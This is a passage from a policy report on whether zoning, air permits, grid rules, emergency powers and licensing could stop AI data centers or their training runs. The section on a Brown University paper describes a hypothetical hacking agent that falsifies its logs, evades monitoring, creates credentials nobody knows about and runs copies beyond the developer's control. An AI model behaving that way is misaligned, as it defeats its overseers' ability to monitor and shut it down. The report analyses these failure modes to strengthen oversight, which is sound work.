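Approval to build normally lasts once the building stands. In the development agreement, the city recognizes that Vantage's interests in building and operating a data center under the zoning rules "are vested", so the city can't easily take away the right by changing the rules later. A clause about property tax also allows "all data center campus operations and uses". Switching from serving models to training them would therefore probably need no new permission from the city.

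One exception is the neighboring Town of Port Washington, a separate local government, which reviews its conditional-use permits every two years unless a permit sets a different interval, according to its *Port Washington Code* (2025). A conditional use is one that the zoning rules allow only case by case. The reviews check whether the owner is obeying the permit's existing conditions, so they would involve AI only if a condition did.

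Air permits come closer to being approval to run. Wisconsin DNR's *Facility Information for 246185280 Vantage WI-1* lists separate permits to construct and to operate the campus's sources of pollution. Federal law limits operating permits for major polluters to five years. The right to operate ends when the permit expires unless the owner applies for renewal in time. A timely application generally keeps the old permit in force until the agency decides, so the arrangement isn't default-off. Vantage applied as a minor source, so the five-year limit wouldn't apply while it remains one.

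Courts can also order polluters to stop, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency can issue emergency orders lasting up to 60 days. At Port Washington, such an order could shut down the generators while the accelerators kept running on grid power. At a site that runs on its own gas turbines, as originally planned for OpenAI's in Abilene, the same order could stop the computing too. The agency would still need evidence of dangerous pollution, so it couldn't issue an order just because a model was dangerous.

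### Planning permission in England

England combines many of these land-use questions in planning permission. The local council decides based on its development plan and other relevant planning considerations. It normally has 13 weeks for a major project, or 16 if the project needs an environmental impact assessment. The developer then usually has three years to start work, and once the building is finished, the permission normally lasts indefinitely. A council can order a lawful use to stop, but a minister must confirm the order and the council must pay compensation.

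Ministers can also "call in" an application and decide it themselves. They have a similar power over appeals, which they used in July 2024 for proposed data centers in Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire. Ministers must still decide these cases on planning grounds, so taking one over does not make AI risk a reason to refuse permission. No federal official in the United States has a general power of this kind over local zoning.

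### The local votes of 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Another common figure, 33 of 45 measures passed, comes from a partial count by the website Data Centers on the Ballot early the next morning. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported at the time that six more measures were on track to pass and that five places had posted no results.

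Other totals also differ. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of at least 50 for the whole year by the election website Ballotpedia. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (Fox 2 Detroit, 2026) cites a consulting firm's figure of 44 restrictive measures approved in November. The totals may also differ because some places voted on several related questions at once, which can be counted in different ways. In all these counts, Harwood, North Dakota, is the only place where voters sided with the industry, by rejecting extra review of large industrial projects.

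Ohio had the most measures. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists eight cities that banned data centers with a power demand above 25 MW, or above 7.5 MW in Urbana's case. Three other places banned new data centers of any size. Grove City chose to hold a citywide vote on each large project, and Piqua and Urbana removed officials from office.

Voters' main reason for opposing data centers was the cost of electricity. WVXU reports that people feared rising bills when they were already struggling, and also worried about noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), a Florida organizer says utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on a door. The NBC exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so it doesn't show how many voters were worried about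 AI itself.

These limits don't match AI risk very well. At Colossus's ratio of accelerators to power, a 25 MW site could still hold nearly 17,000 accelerators. That many H100s working at full speed would reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 17 hours. A Kansas measure described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The 1,300 MW Lighthouse campus would be exempt from such a rule if it used only 22,000 gallons a day. The same limits could block a large data center that only stores photos and email.

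Counties and municipalities have also adopted moratoria, which pause new projects while officials write rules. For example, the Village of Ashwaubenon's *Ordinance O6-1-26*, in Wisconsin, stops the village from accepting applications for data centers that are 20 MW or more or have at least 100,000 square feet of floor space. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState, while Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centers.

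These votes mostly affect future projects. In Ohio, data centers that already have permits will largely go ahead, WVXU reports. The National Law Review expects existing sites to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. In April 2026, 66% of Port Washington voters supported requiring public approval for large tax-funded development districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. By then the city had approved Lighthouse, and construction was under way.

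### Could a local permit require a kill switch?

A local authority could try to require the operator to install equipment that lets an official shut down the site, which would support a stop order. It could also grant a temporary permit that the operator must renew. This would be closer to default-off, but the accelerators would keep working if the operator ignored the deadline.

Neither kind of condition would be completely new. Local rules already restrict when equipment may run. Standards from Rush County, Indiana (2026) would allow backup-generator tests only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., with 48 hours' notice to the neighbors. Months after approving the Lighthouse project, Port Washington decided to end round-the-clock construction there and gave Vantage a month to adjust, TMJ4 News reports. But these rules deal with noise and disturbance, which are ordinary reasons for local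 regulation.

AI risk is much harder to defend in court as a reason to restrict a permit. American cities and counties have only the powers that their states give them. In Wisconsin, a 2017 law called Act 67 set uniform rules for how local governments review conditional-use permits, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Local Zoning Ordinance Options for CUPs After 2017 Wis Act 67* (2017). The act requires conditions to be reasonable and based on substantial evidence, which excludes speculation. It also allows conditions on a permit's duration and renewal.

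A Wisconsin village could probably require data centers to renew their permits every few years if it treated them as a conditional use, as the Village of Hobart's *Ordinance 2026- (Data Centers)* (2026) would. To refuse renewal because of a model's abilities, however, the village would need evidence about that model, most of which the developer would hold, and experts who could interpret it. It would also have little reason to look for that evidence, because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere while the tax revenue would stay in the village.

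A city could more easily justify requiring a shutoff on fire safety grounds. It could ask for an emergency power-off control that firefighters can reach from outside the building, but it would probably have no authority to use it to stop an AI system.

The Constitution also requires that when a local government demands land or money in return for a permit, the demand be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A requirement to install a switch would more likely count as ordinary regulation, which is easier to defend. But using the switch could be expensive, because the owner of a $15 billion campus left idle for months might sue for compensation.

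States can also take zoning powers away from local governments. Representative Ro Khanna's "Data Center Bill of Rights" would protect communities that refuse a data center from being overruled by their state, but it is a House resolution with no legal force, according to TechRadar's *A step too far?*.

Congress could limit local power too, as it did for nuclear energy. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons, but only because the state wasn't regulating radiation safety, which Congress had reserved for the federal government. If Congress similarly took over AI safety, a county might still be able to refuse a data center because of its effect on electricity bills, but not because of the AI models it would train.

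A new local condition would be hardest to apply to a campus that already has vested rights, such as Lighthouse, but a state or federal rule might still apply. In the development agreement, Vantage promises to keep every permit and license that "any governmental authority may require" for the project's operation. If Wisconsin or Congress began requiring approval to operate, running the campus without it would also break Vantage's contract with the city.

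In England, government policy requires planning conditions to be necessary, relevant to planning and to the development, enforceable, precise and reasonable. A council that demanded an AI shutdown switch today would struggle to show that it was relevant to planning. The national regulations under NC12 would help, because planning authorities would have to "have regard" to the accompanying guidance, according to the text from the UK Parliament. That means they would have to consider it but could depart from it for good reason.

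A developer could object that a planning condition was unnecessary if the regulations already required shutdown equipment. The council's best answer would be that it could check the building's electrical design before construction, when it would be much cheaper to add a way to shut down the accelerators separately from the cooling.

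## What do power-grid rules decide, and could a grid operator stop an AI system?

Power-grid rules decide whether the grid can supply a data center reliably, who pays for the new equipment, and who loses power first in a shortage. They don't cover what the data center computes. A utility can cut a site off from the grid, and Texas requires a way to do this at most big sites connected since the start of 2026. But no American grid rule appears to let anyone cut off a site because an AI system is dangerous, and many data centers could keep running without the grid.

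### Who oversees a large load?

A large load is a customer whose electricity demand is big enough to fall under special grid rules. Texas sets the threshold at 75 MW, and federal regulators have suggested 50 MW. At Colossus's ratio of accelerators to power, a site just under the Texas threshold could hold about 50,000 accelerators, and a site just under the suggested federal one could hold about 33,000. Both numbers exceed the size of the cluster that probably trained GPT-4.

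JD Supra's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* points out that regulating these customers requires local, state and federal bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has the broadest authority, but it covers only part of the system.

| Body | What it mainly decides | What it can do about a site that is already running |
|---|---|---|
| Local utility | How to connect the site and deliver its power | Disconnect it for reasons in the service rules, such as unpaid bills, unsafe wiring or an order to shed load |
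| State utility commission | Retail rates and terms of service | Change the rules the utility follows, including who loses power first |
| Regional grid operator, such as PJM | How to balance supply and demand across the region | Order utilities to cut demand in a power emergency |
| FERC | Rates and terms for interstate transmission and wholesale power | Approve, reject or demand changes to the grid operator's rules |
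| NERC | Reliability standards for the grid | Investigate violations by the companies its standards cover |

NERC's standards are mandatory, and FERC enforces them, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026).

The main Texas grid has few links to other states, so FERC has little authority over how customers connect to it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid under the state's Public Utility Commission.

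### How a data center gets connected

Interconnection is the process of getting permission to connect a site to the grid. A large project may need new transmission lines, substations or power plants before it can connect. The National Law Review's *Who Pays When the Power Doesn’t Arrive?* describes a hypothetical developer who learns after starting construction that the power will come several years late.

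The details vary by region. The steps below combine common practice with recent rules from the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (Senate Bill 6) and FERC's June 2026 orders.

1. The company applies for a certain amount of power at a certain place. In Texas, it must show that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, and disclose any similar request in the state that could lead it to drop this one. These demands discourage companies from reserving power for projects they may never build.
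2. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid. They check whether lines and transformers would overload, whether voltage would stay within limits, and whether the grid would remain stable if a line failed or the site suddenly dropped off.
3. The engineers list the upgrades the grid needs, and the grid companies and the customer settle who will pay for them.
4. The company signs an agreement, provides financial security and pays for the required equipment.
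5. The utility turns on the power, often in stages as the buildings fill up.

FERC thinks the study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. But in some regions it takes about nine months, according to the law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

Much of the process deals with cost, because other customers could be left paying for a power line to a data center that never opens. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed that customers across the region cover at most $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million for each connection point, whichever is less. The data center would cover the rest. The $25 million limit applies to any request above 50 MW, so a 1,000 MW site would get no more help than a 50 MW one.

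None of these steps involves a review of the AI models the site will train or serve. Engineers may care that demand swings when thousands of accelerators start and stop together during a training run, but only because the swings could damage equipment. After the site is connected, a company can switch from serving models to training them without a new study if it stays within its agreed power limits. It can also replace its accelerators with ones that do more computation per watt, and the site could then train a much more capable model without drawing more power.

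### The off-switch in Texas Senate Bill 6

Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The bill contains three ways to reduce a data center's demand, and its 75 MW threshold applies to only two of them.

| Power | Which sites | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Most sites connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, with no minimum size | The grid operator has to cut customers off to keep the grid stable | The site loses some or all of its grid power |
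| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 MW that can supply at least half their own demand from backup generators | ERCOT has used up nearly all the reserves it can buy | The site must switch to backup power or reduce its demand |
| Paid reductions | Sites of at least 75 MW that volunteer | ERCOT expects an emergency and gives at least 24 hours' notice | The site reduces its demand until the emergency ends |

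Load shedding is the strongest of these powers. When power plants can't meet demand, a grid operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers, because otherwise the whole grid could collapse. ERCOT did this during a winter storm in February 2021, and millions of Texans lost power.

The utility must have a protocol for cutting demand at each site covered by the load-shedding rule, and must install "any necessary equipment or technology" before connecting the site. The utility chooses the equipment, and could install a breaker that it opens remotely or send a signal to the customer's own controls. It must also try to coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities.

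Texas therefore already requires what amounts to a remote off-switch for a building's grid supply. It works by stop order, so the data center keeps drawing power until somebody tells the utility to cut it. Senate Bill 6 allows its use only during a power shortage. If ERCOT learned that an AI agent in a Texas data center was hacking into hospitals, the law wouldn't let it cut the power when the grid had enough.

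The Texas legislature could add a second trigger with little or no change to the equipment. Someone would still have to tell ERCOT which building to disconnect, because its engineers have no way to judge an AI model. The backup order would need a bigger change, because a site can obey it by starting its generators, which keep the accelerators running.

The same law sets deadlines for reviewing requests from large new customers that want to take power directly from an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the utility commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the law treats the arrangement as approved, which is the opposite of default-off.

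### Where the federal rules stand

In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked FERC to start writing a national rule for connecting data centers to the grid. His proposal covered loads of 20 MW or more that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. FERC had traditionally left such connections to the states, and state regulators objected. By June 2026, FERC had received more than 3,500 pages of comments.

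FERC (2026) then issued "show cause" orders instead of a rule, requiring the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. It left the original rulemaking open in case it wants to act in parts of the country without such an operator. It also declined to claim any new authority over connecting data centers. According to FERC's fact sheet, states still choose and site power plants and set the terms of retail electricity sales.

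The orders mainly address speed and cost, but they also call for live data on each large site's power use and a way to disconnect the site remotely, at the customer's expense. If the grid operators adopt these measures, an off-switch meant to protect the grid, like the one in Texas, could become standard across much of the country.

A FERC ruling suggests that a grid operator couldn't repurpose this equipment on its own. The grid operator PJM expects to run short of power from 2027, largely because of data centers. It planned to curtail new large loads first in an emergency, unless they had brought matching power supplies. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

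FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do, but he wants state regulators to write those rules, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports. If the grid operator PJM can't decide alone to cut off data centers first during a power shortage, which is clearly its responsibility to manage, it would have a much weaker case for cutting one off over AI risk.

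The six grid operators filed their proposals in November. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes several new kinds of service for data centers that agree to interruptions in return for a faster connection. Under PJM's version, a site would have to show that it can reduce its grid use within five minutes of an instruction. A site that disobeyed an instruction would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it permanently. Under one optional plan, the Southwest Power Pool would cut customers' grid use to zero whenever the local price of electricity rose above $25 per megawatt-hour.

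A company that signs up for such a plan could design its data center to stop often, which would also make an emergency shutdown easier. But the limits apply only to power taken from the grid, so the company could instead buy generators and keep computing through every interruption.

PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days of its November 16 filing and to let most of its new service rules take effect on March 16, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. As of early December 2026, the United States has a Texas law, six regional proposals and an unfinished federal rulemaking, none of which makes AI risk a reason to refuse or cut off power.

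### Ireland's conditions for connecting

Other governments ration connections more openly. Data centers used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, far more than in most countries. In 2021, the Irish energy regulator told grid companies to consider where a proposed data center would be, whether it could generate its own power, and whether it could use less power when asked. In practice, this stopped most new data center connections around Dublin.

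A new Irish policy in December 2025 again allowed data centers to connect to the grid, provided they supply generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand they want to connect. They must also arrange for new renewable projects in Ireland to cover most of their annual electricity use. Singapore, which has little room for new power plants, has companies compete for a limited amount of data center capacity and favors those with cleaner energy.

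Both countries make a data center meet public goals before it gets power, so a government could in principle add AI safety to those goals. But Ireland's policy could make the grid less effective as a kill switch, because a data center that builds its matching generation on site may be able to run without the grid. The proposal from New England's grid operator could have the same effect, since it would require large customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies.

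### Emergency powers over electricity

American emergency law on electricity is mostly meant to keep power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a war or a power emergency. In January 2026, the Energy Department used it during a winter storm so that grid operators could call on backup generators at data centers. The section doesn't mention cutting off a customer, and a company would have good grounds to challenge an order to do so.

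Congress added Section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect or restore critical parts of the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, but the Secretary can extend it while the emergency continues. It can bind users of those parts of the grid as well as their owners, so it might apply to a data center.

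The emergency has to threaten the grid itself, through something such as a cyberattack, a physical attack or a solar storm. An AI agent taking over power-plant controls might qualify, although lawyers could dispute whether software that nobody told to attack had committed a "malicious act". An agent extorting money from hospitals wouldn't qualify.

A utility's service rules usually let it disconnect a customer without notice if there is a dangerous condition, such as faulty wiring that could start a fire. A utility that applied these rules to a dangerous AI model could face a large lawsuit if a court disagreed with that interpretation, so it would probably want a court order first.

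### The Brown University report

In their October 2026 paper on cutting power to AI systems, Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials couldn't lawfully cut an escaped system's power fast enough. They place a power cut at the top of a ladder of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
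| 2 | Disconnect the system from networks and cancel its passwords and access keys | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
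| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchange points and the building's owner | Many companies must act, one missed connection is enough to defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The lower rungs already show some weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that AI agents in testing may be able to get around monitoring, and say that agents have obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

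Their main example is the hacking agent described earlier, which a firm runs in a shared data center. Monitoring fails because the agent's logs are false. Canceling its access doesn't work either, because it has used the firm's verified billing account to create more credentials, and nobody has a complete list of them. The developer's license with the firm covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to shut down the finished agent.

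Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. If a system threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In this example the damage is serious, but companies and judges would still expect officials to follow the law.

They give four reasons why officials might have to resort to the grid. The developer might refuse to act, perhaps for commercial reasons. The developer might be unable to act. The AI might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that the AI was out of control. A capable AI could cause all four at once, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities.

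The paper then identifies five ways a power-cut order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Backup power is a problem in the hacking example, though finding the building is not. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

Besides the 2024 and 2026 disturbances described earlier, Northern Virginia had another such event in February 2025, when about 40 data centers switched to backup power at the same moment after a high-voltage line malfunctioned. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Christie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. The data centers' equipment worked as its owners intended, and it would also switch to backup power if a utility disconnected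 the data centers to stop an AI system.

Cutting grid power also seems poorly suited to the hacking example. The utility would disconnect every tenant in the building, and the backup generators would then keep them all running, along with the agent. The data center's operator could switch off the firm's racks without affecting other customers. This supports the paper's conclusion that a court order is the realistic route and the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

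Axios also notes that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". If the hacking agent had rented space in five buildings, officials would have to shut down all five at about the same time, possibly in five states.

Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. This is a fair criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, which mostly leaves the method to the company. It applies less to Britain's NC12, with its required equipment and regular exercises, though the paper covers only the United States.

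The paper also covers only data centers that serve finished models. Training is a better target for a power cut because a large run needs far more electricity than most backup systems can supply for long, and it can't easily move to another building. The paper's pessimistic conclusion about the grid therefore doesn't apply to stopping the training of a new model.

### Is electricity a useful lever anyway?

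People who favor using the energy system to govern AI point out that electricity is physical and the authorities already control access to it. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide and slow to replace because it needs land, transformers, a substation and a connection agreement, whereas someone can copy a model in minutes or smuggle a crate of chips. A government could ask the data center's operator who will use the site, whether they will train large models there, and how to shut it down, and refuse to connect the site until it gets satisfactory answers.

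A power company can make its terms depend on the type of computation. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, for example, has a separate class of service for cryptocurrency mining, and it can charge customers extra if they get a connection for another purpose and then mine cryptocurrency. Utilities also commonly wait for a building inspector's approval before they turn on a new building's permanent power supply. An AI regulator could give a similar approval, so the utility wouldn't have to judge any models itself.

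Such an approval could be default-off if the regulator had to renew it and the utility had to disconnect the site when it lapsed. This would work with existing accelerators, a large advantage over licensed chips, but it would need a new law. The comparison with Hydro-Québec's rules is also limited. Those rules exist because cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of electricity, which is a utility's ordinary concern, and a utility can recognize a mining operation more easily than it can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

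The argument is strongest for very large new training sites, whose owners want a grid connection badly enough to accept conditions. It is weak for stopping models that have already been trained. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' example might need only a few racks in a building that has had power for years, and the utility would see nothing unusual in the building's electricity use.

### What on-site generation changes

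Some companies are planning their own power plants because grid connections take so long. The climate writer McKibben writes in *Amazon Crime* that Amazon's planned site in Pecos, Texas, would have 35 large gas turbines. If a site like that had no grid connection, it wouldn't need an interconnection study, and neither ERCOT nor the local utility could cut its power by opening a breaker.

A data center that generates its own power with gas turbines usually gets its fuel from a pipeline, so the pipeline company could stop the turbines by closing a valve, unless the site had another fuel in storage. Cutting off gas is therefore a possible way to shut down sites that don't depend on the grid, but officials would face the same legal problem as with electricity, because a dangerous AI model isn't a normal reason to cut off a customer.

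Financial rules could make on-site power less attractive. Large customers that generate their own power can sometimes subtract it from the demand used to calculate their grid charges. PJM proposes to cap this subtraction at 50 MW, with some exemptions. A 500 MW site that generated all its own power but kept a grid connection would then pay charges on 450 MW. The cap would make that arrangement more expensive, but it wouldn't stop a company from building the power plant.

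Even a small amount of backup can matter, like the diesel generators planned for the Lighthouse campus in Wisconsin.

| Site | Own power | What could keep running after a grid disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse, first phase | 87 MW out of 1,300 MW | Up to about 58,000 of 870,000 accelerators, until the diesel ran out |
| A site with full diesel backup | All of its demand | Everything, until the diesel ran out |
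| A site with its own gas plant | All of its demand | Everything, for as long as gas arrived |

The Lighthouse figure uses Colossus's power ratio and assumes that the data center's operator gave all the backup power to accelerators and their cooling, though in practice some would go to other equipment. But even a tenth of those accelerators could run a great many copies of a finished model, or one agent that somebody urgently wanted to stop. A grid disconnection would end a training run that needed the whole campus but leave that agent running.

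To shut such a site down completely, officials would need to know about its backup power in advance. Senate Bill 6 requires large customers in Texas to report their backup generation to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. But the requirement covers only backup that can serve at least half of a site's demand. A Texas campus with the same generators as Lighthouse would be far below that level, so it wouldn't have to report them under this rule.

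## Should building an AI training data center require explicit approval?

Approval to build would be most useful for very large new training sites, because they are hard to hide and refusing them costs least before construction starts. On its own it would be a weak control, since the decision comes before anyone knows which models the site will train. American companies already have to pass the first two gates in this table, while the other two are only proposals.

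| Gate | Question | Who decides | If nobody answers | Can officials withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building permit | Does the building meet local codes and land-use rules? | City, county or state officials | Construction normally waits | Rarely, once the building stands |
| Grid connection | Can the grid supply the site, and who pays? | Utility, grid operator and energy regulators | The site gets no grid power, but may generate its own | Mostly for power emergencies, unpaid bills or unsafe equipment |
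| Approval to build | Is the AI risk from a site of this size and design acceptable? | A public body that a new law would have to name | Construction can't start | Yes during construction; afterwards it has little effect unless the law also covers operation |
| Approval to run | Is it still safe to let these accelerators work? | The key holder | The accelerators stop when their current permission runs out | Yes, by refusing the next renewal |

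### What the moratorium bill would freeze

The best-known American bill to restrict construction because of AI is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 4214 on March 25. A press release from his office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. The copy on her website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same definition and the same conditions for ending the freeze as the Senate bill.

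The bill treats connected sites under common control as one data center. It covers a data center that meets either of two tests:

- The operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It has a capacity or peak demand above 20 MW, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

The bill doesn't define "at scale", so the freeze could also apply to sites below 20 MW that train models, such as a 5 MW site.

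The second test doesn't mention AI, so it could cover a new supercomputer for climate research. It could also cover cryptocurrency mines, some of which cool their machines by submerging them in liquid. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, and a new liquid-cooled mine of that size would legally be an "artificial intelligence data center".

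From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed". Crews would have to stop work on half-finished campuses, and owners of existing sites probably couldn't install newer accelerators. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective
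- workers share in the economic gains, including through policies that prevent AI from displacing jobs
- new data centers create union jobs, receive no subsidies, and don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject each new data center or upgrade

One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* quotes the bill as requiring "comprehensive AI legislation", but that phrase appears in the summary *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) and not in the bill.

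The conditions include approval based on AI risk, but only for products. Communities would have a say over buildings, on any grounds. After the freeze, a company with local consent could build a huge training site without any public body considering what it might train there. The company would need federal approval only to release a model, which would be too late to prevent an accident with an unreleased model, such as the Hugging Face breach.

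Some of the conditions are so broad that critics could always say Congress hadn't met them. For example, probably no law could ensure that a large data center does no harm to the environment. This might not matter in practice, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. But the moratorium would stay in place if Congress deadlocked over how to end it.

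The bill would require the Energy Secretary to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. The reports would cover 11 subjects, including water use, noise and wages, but not the number of accelerators or what they compute. The Secretary could find this out through subpoenas and inspections, but the bill wouldn't require this.

In March, the Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), which PBS carried, called the bill unlikely to advance in either house. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) still listed the House version as pending in committee at the end of August. Both versions will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes them first.

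The Senate has since moved in the opposite direction on energy, voting 62 to 33 on November 19 to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The bill also has a 20 MW threshold, but uses it to make larger data centers pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The bill now needs the House's approval.

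### Licensing, registration and inspection

No bill before Congress appears to have a federal agency judge each proposed data center on AI risk, though a less prominent one may exist. The closest existing power applies to data centers in other countries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the advanced chips these sites need are often subject to US export controls. The US government can therefore hold up a data center abroad by refusing an export license for its chips, but it has no similar control over data centers in the United States.

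Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would regulate models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, developers would have to give the federal government access to their most capable models, but they could release them without its approval and without fixing the problems it found.

Two plans from outside government to prevent superintelligence, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, include licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* would require a license above 10¹⁷ operations a second (about 100 H100s) and *Keep the Future Human* above 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s). A limit on processing speed could apply when a data center opens or expands, so it wouldn't necessarily require approval before construction.

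A milder option is to make companies report their large sites. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this for cloud companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second and very fast internal networks, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that companies report large data centers and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and notify the government before they start a frontier training run. Reporting doesn't stop companies from building or training, but the government needs to know about a site before it can inspect it or shut it down.

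Papers about halting AI usually go further and propose registered, inspected data centers. Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included on-site inspectors, and seven included a register of chip locations. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to inspecting data centers or monitoring them continuously, but they think moving the world's AI chips into a small number of registered sites would take significant effort.

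The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules of this kind. Each country would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and connections, and update it at least every 90 days.

The treaty's article on chip sites doesn't require approval to construct a data center. But countries would have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and an international body would have to approve each move. A company could therefore finish a data center and then be unable to fill it with chips.

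Requiring approval for chip deliveries could work better than requiring it for construction. By the time the chips are ready to ship, the company should know more about how it will use them. The rule would also cover chips installed in a converted warehouse or as an upgrade to an existing data center. A refusal would leave the company with an empty building, but it could probably sell the chips to someone with approval.

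### Reactors and Singapore's data centers

In the United States, a nuclear plant needs permission both to be built and to operate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses these plants as an example for AI regulation, and calls the requirement that they include accident-prevention features "directly applicable". The paper also argues that licensing AI would be constitutional. A permit to build a data center should be easier to defend than a license to release a model, because the data center's owner has a weaker claim that the permit restricts speech.

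Traditionally, a power company got a construction permit, built the nuclear plant and then applied for an operating license. The second review protected the public from a badly built reactor, but it meant the company could be refused a license after it had spent the money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because local and state officials would not support a plan to evacuate the area in an accident. It received its full operating license in 1989, after its owner had agreed with the state to close it.

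Regulators have since offered a combined license that settles most questions before construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still confirm that the finished plant meets the agreed criteria before the operator loads fuel. Regulators could similarly approve plans for an AI data center's shutdown equipment and security before construction, then require an inspection before the first accelerator runs.

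Power reactors are a poor comparison for AI data centers. A reactor has a single purpose, and regulators can learn most of what they need to know about how it could go wrong by studying its design. A data center's dangers depend mainly on its software, which can change within hours. Regulators also know much more about reactor accidents than anyone knows about how to predict a new model's abilities.

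Nuclear licenses are also far too long for this purpose. An initial license lasts up to 40 years, and a timely renewal request keeps it in force while regulators consider the request. Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, ran for about five years past its license's original expiry date this way. Nuclear plants therefore have approval to run, but that approval isn't default-off.

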